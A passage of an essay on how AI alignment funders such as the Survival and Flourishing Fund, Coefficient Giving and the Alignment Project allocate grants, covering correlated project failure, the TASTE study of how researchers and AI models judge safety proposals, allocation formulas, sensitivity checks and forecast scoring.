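In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund also introduced matching pledges, under which Tallinn pays only if outside donors give too. Applicants who accepted a pledge got a boost in the calculation to reflect the outside money it would attract. The boost is fair if the donors would otherwise have spent that money on something less useful, but if they would have given it to another alignment group, the calculation counts money that alignment research would have received anyway.

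Alignment projects may also fail together. Suppose five projects try to catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that AI models write out. If later models stop reasoning in readable text, all five lose most of their value. Shared failure could matter more to an alignment funder than to a firm. A firm adds up the profits from its projects, and the expected total is the same whether they fail together or separately. If alignment needs only one method that works, the funder cares about the chance of at least one success. Five independent projects with a 20% chance each have a 67% chance of producing at least one success, while five that succeed or fail together have a 20% chance.

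A funder would therefore gain more than a firm from a model that allowed for projects failing together, but it has even less information to put into such a model. Coefficient Giving deals with one shared uncertainty, when transformative AI (AI that would drastically change society) will arrive, by dividing work among teams. One team plans for arrival within a few years, and Coefficient Giving describes its other AI teams as hedging across different dates.

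If transformative AI comes that soon, funders have little time to learn from results. A firm can use the outcome of one five-year project to improve its forecasts for the next, but an alignment funder may have to commit most of its money before it sees the outcome of its first large grants. Waiting for better estimates would also leave organisations less time to hire and expand.

In some ways, a funder can use a formula more easily than a firm can. An applicant can often do useful work with part of the money it requests, so a funder rarely faces the all-or-nothing choices that complicate a firm's problem. Coefficient Giving made 226 grants in 2025, according to the bulletin. That is many more decisions than a business unit with twenty candidate projects makes, so the funder has more chances to test its short-term forecasts. But on balance, the lack of measurable results and the dependence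 on other funders make the formula's inputs worse than those of most firms.

### How well experts and AI models judge proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested whether AI models could tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. They first had to measure how far researchers agree with each other.

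An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them judged each question's proposals, with about six minutes per proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

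| Preferences between proposals for the same question | Agreement | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 370 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 353 |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 76 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 65 |

Overall, the researchers' preferences agreed no more often than the 50% expected from guessing, and discussion did not help. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, which was true of fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. In the final test, estimated agreement was 77% on the 92 pairs with strong confidence and scores at least two points apart. A funder's typical decision is probably harder than these clear cases.

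Each person's judgement can be useful even when agreement is low. If one proposal in each pair is better, and two people independently identify it 62% of the time, they will agree on only 53% of pairs. Averaging several people's scores would then be more accurate than relying on one person's. But averaging will not remove a mistaken belief about what works if everyone shares it, and agreement will not reveal it.

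The test may understate how well experts choose grants. One model wrote all the proposals, so they probably differed less in quality than real applications do, and the researchers could not take into account who would carry out the work. A commenter on the online post about *TASTE* also objected that the conditions did not allow a considered opinion. Six minutes is much less than the four weeks a sponsor spends with an Alignment Project applicant, but it may be close to the time that many of the 800 outlines received.

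AI models could not reliably pick the proposal the researchers preferred. The best one, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, but only 48% when it used less reasoning. None of the other models was clearly better than chance, and the lowest score was about 41%. With 92 pairs, guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Without the question, their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A funder could correct for both problems, but it should test the corrected model on its own past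 applications before using it. The test measures agreement with researchers, and nobody knows which of the proposals would have led to useful research.

### Whether a formula should set the amounts

Unreliable inputs alone are not a reason to prefer human judgement to a formula. A grantmaker who decides without a model relies on the same uncertain beliefs about which research will work, and combines them less consistently. In the studies that Dawes reviewed, simple formulas usually predicted better than the experts who supplied or used the same information. On this view, a funder with poor estimates should use a simple formula and not adjust it.

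There are three objections to choosing grants by formula. Grantmakers often know things that are not in the ratings, such as that a team's leader is about to resign or that another funder has already agreed to pay. Dawes could also test his formulas against outcomes, such as students' grades. Finally, a funder whose formula gives too much weight to one kind of research might not notice for years.

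The last reply is that recommenders may change their ratings once a formula controls the money. If two recommenders both like the group running the deception tests, each can rate it low, leave the other to fund it and spend the money on a personal favourite. If both do this, the group gets nothing. Discussion makes this harder, and recommenders may be too honest to try it, but a donor has reason to check the formula's allocation before paying.

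These replies support keeping a person in charge, but they don't justify ignoring the computed amounts. They also apply more strongly to some models than to others. A mean-variance model of alignment projects would need returns and covariances that nobody can measure or estimate, so its output should carry little weight. The S-process needs only comparisons between organisations and limits the damage from a single error, so it's reasonable to treat its amounts as the default and ask for a written reason for each change. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn can make grants that the process did not recommend, so the formula isn't binding even there.

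A funder can find out what a tool adds by using it only late in the selection process. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes how the organisation ran its normal selection, then showed AI-written reports to key decision makers before they finished the shortlist. The reports included points that human reviewers had missed and helped with borderline proposals. An alignment funder could similarly choose its grants first, then look at where a formula's allocation differs.

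### Scores as a basis for discussion

Firms that score projects often value the discussion more than the total score, and the results of TASTE suggest which disagreements discussion can resolve. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the paired discussions. In 32% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, both found it confusing, or one didn't know about earlier work. A few minutes of discussion can often clear up such problems. In another 44%, the researchers had different expectations of a technique or of future AI, or weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Discussion can show a funder what these disagreements are about but will seldom resolve them.

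Four researchers spent 90 minutes scoring 15 proposals and an hour discussing them, or 40 minutes of staff time per proposal. At that rate, the Alignment Project's 101 shortlisted applications would take about 67 hours, which is clearly manageable, and all 800 outlines would take about 530. Coefficient Giving's 226 grants would take about 150 hours, which is very little for a budget of $1 billion, but getting four busy people to score every grant could slow down decisions that now take days, so it could reserve the method for its largest grants. It should also record how confident each person is, because in TASTE other researchers reliably shared only the confident judgements made after discussion.

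### Sensitivity checks

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) contains a simple sensitivity check. The fund computed who would receive the money if the 2025 budget had been $5 million or $15 million larger. Here are three of the organisations:

| Organisation | With $5 million more | With $15 million more |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | $780,000 | $950,000 |
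| Model Evaluation and Threat Research | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $90,000 | $840,000 |

SecureBio is the largest recipient of the first $5 million, but according to the recommenders' curves, it has little use for the next $10 million. A donor who saw only a ranked list of organisations would miss this.

A funder probably knows its budget better than the other inputs, so it would learn more by varying those. It could halve each first-dollar value in turn, leave out one recommender, or assume that another funder will pay for a particular group. Grants that hardly change under these tests need little discussion, so staff can spend their time on the rest.

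These checks take almost no work for a funder that already has the curves, but other funders would have to collect them. Drawing curves for the Alignment Project's shortlist would take about 150 hours if three reviewers each spent half an hour per application. A funder can start with less work by asking each grantmaker what a project would do with half the money and with twice as much.

### Buckets for different assumptions

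The Survival and Flourishing Fund's tracks look like strategic buckets. Alongside its main track, it has a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track, each with its own recommenders and an estimated budget. In 2025, however, the recommendations differed greatly from the estimates:

| Track | Estimate | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Fairness | $2–4 million | $1.80 million |
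| Freedom | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |

The Freedom Track's recommenders directed more than three times as much money as the top of their range, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund notes that recommenders often funded applications outside their own track's theme. The tracks therefore worked as separate panels of judges, which still brings in a variety of opinions but does not guarantee any type of work a share of the money. The fund kept the three tracks for 2026 and planned $10–20 million for the main one.

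A funder that wants to keep its projects from all failing for the same reason should define its buckets by what the projects depend on. For example, it could cap spending on work that assumes AI models will keep reasoning in readable text, and reserve a share for work that would be useful even if transformative AI arrived within two years. Reserving a share means giving up whatever the best excluded project would have achieved, which nobody can express in dollars for alignment research. The funder can at least name that project and ask whether anyone would defend leaving it out.

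Filling a bucket also takes staff time. If Coefficient Giving reserved 10% of $1 billion for a neglected type of work, its staff would have to find more than 50 grants at its 2025 average of about $1.8 million. They might have to persuade people to start new organisations, which takes more staff time per dollar than answering applications. The Alignment Project could try a 10% bucket more easily, because about six projects of average size would fill it.

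### Forecasts to check later

A funder can't check within a year whether a grant made future AI safer, but it can check predictions about what the grant will produce. Before approving a project, a grantmaker could record the probability that the team will hire the researchers it needs, that its main experiment will work, or that another laboratory will use its method within 18 months. The Brier score measures the accuracy of these forecasts by averaging the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

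If writing and later checking the forecasts takes half an hour per grant, 226 grants would take 113 hours, or less than two hours for each of the 70 staff. Some grantmakers will turn out to forecast badly, and their embarrassment may be a bigger problem than the time. Punishing them would encourage safe predictions and perhaps safe grants. A funder would do better to use the scores to decide whose estimates to trust on which subjects.

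Small funders would take longer to learn how well they forecast. Someone guessing at random on 226 yes-or-no questions, each as uncertain as a coin toss, would usually get between 43% and 57% right. With 60 questions, one for each Alignment Project grant, the range is 37% to 63%, so the institute would need several questions per project to recognise moderate skill. Good forecasts of hiring or uptake would not prove that a grantmaker can recognise important research, because a popular method can still fail on more capable systems.

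Funders should also make forecasts for some of the proposals they reject. A firm rarely learns what an abandoned project would have achieved, but a funder sometimes can, because a rejected alignment proposal may get money from someone else. The Alignment Project turned down more than 700 applications. If the institute recorded forecasts for 50 of them and checked two years later which had gone ahead and what they had produced, it could begin to test whether its reviewers had chosen well. The comparison would need care, because the proposals that found other funding were probably among the better ones.
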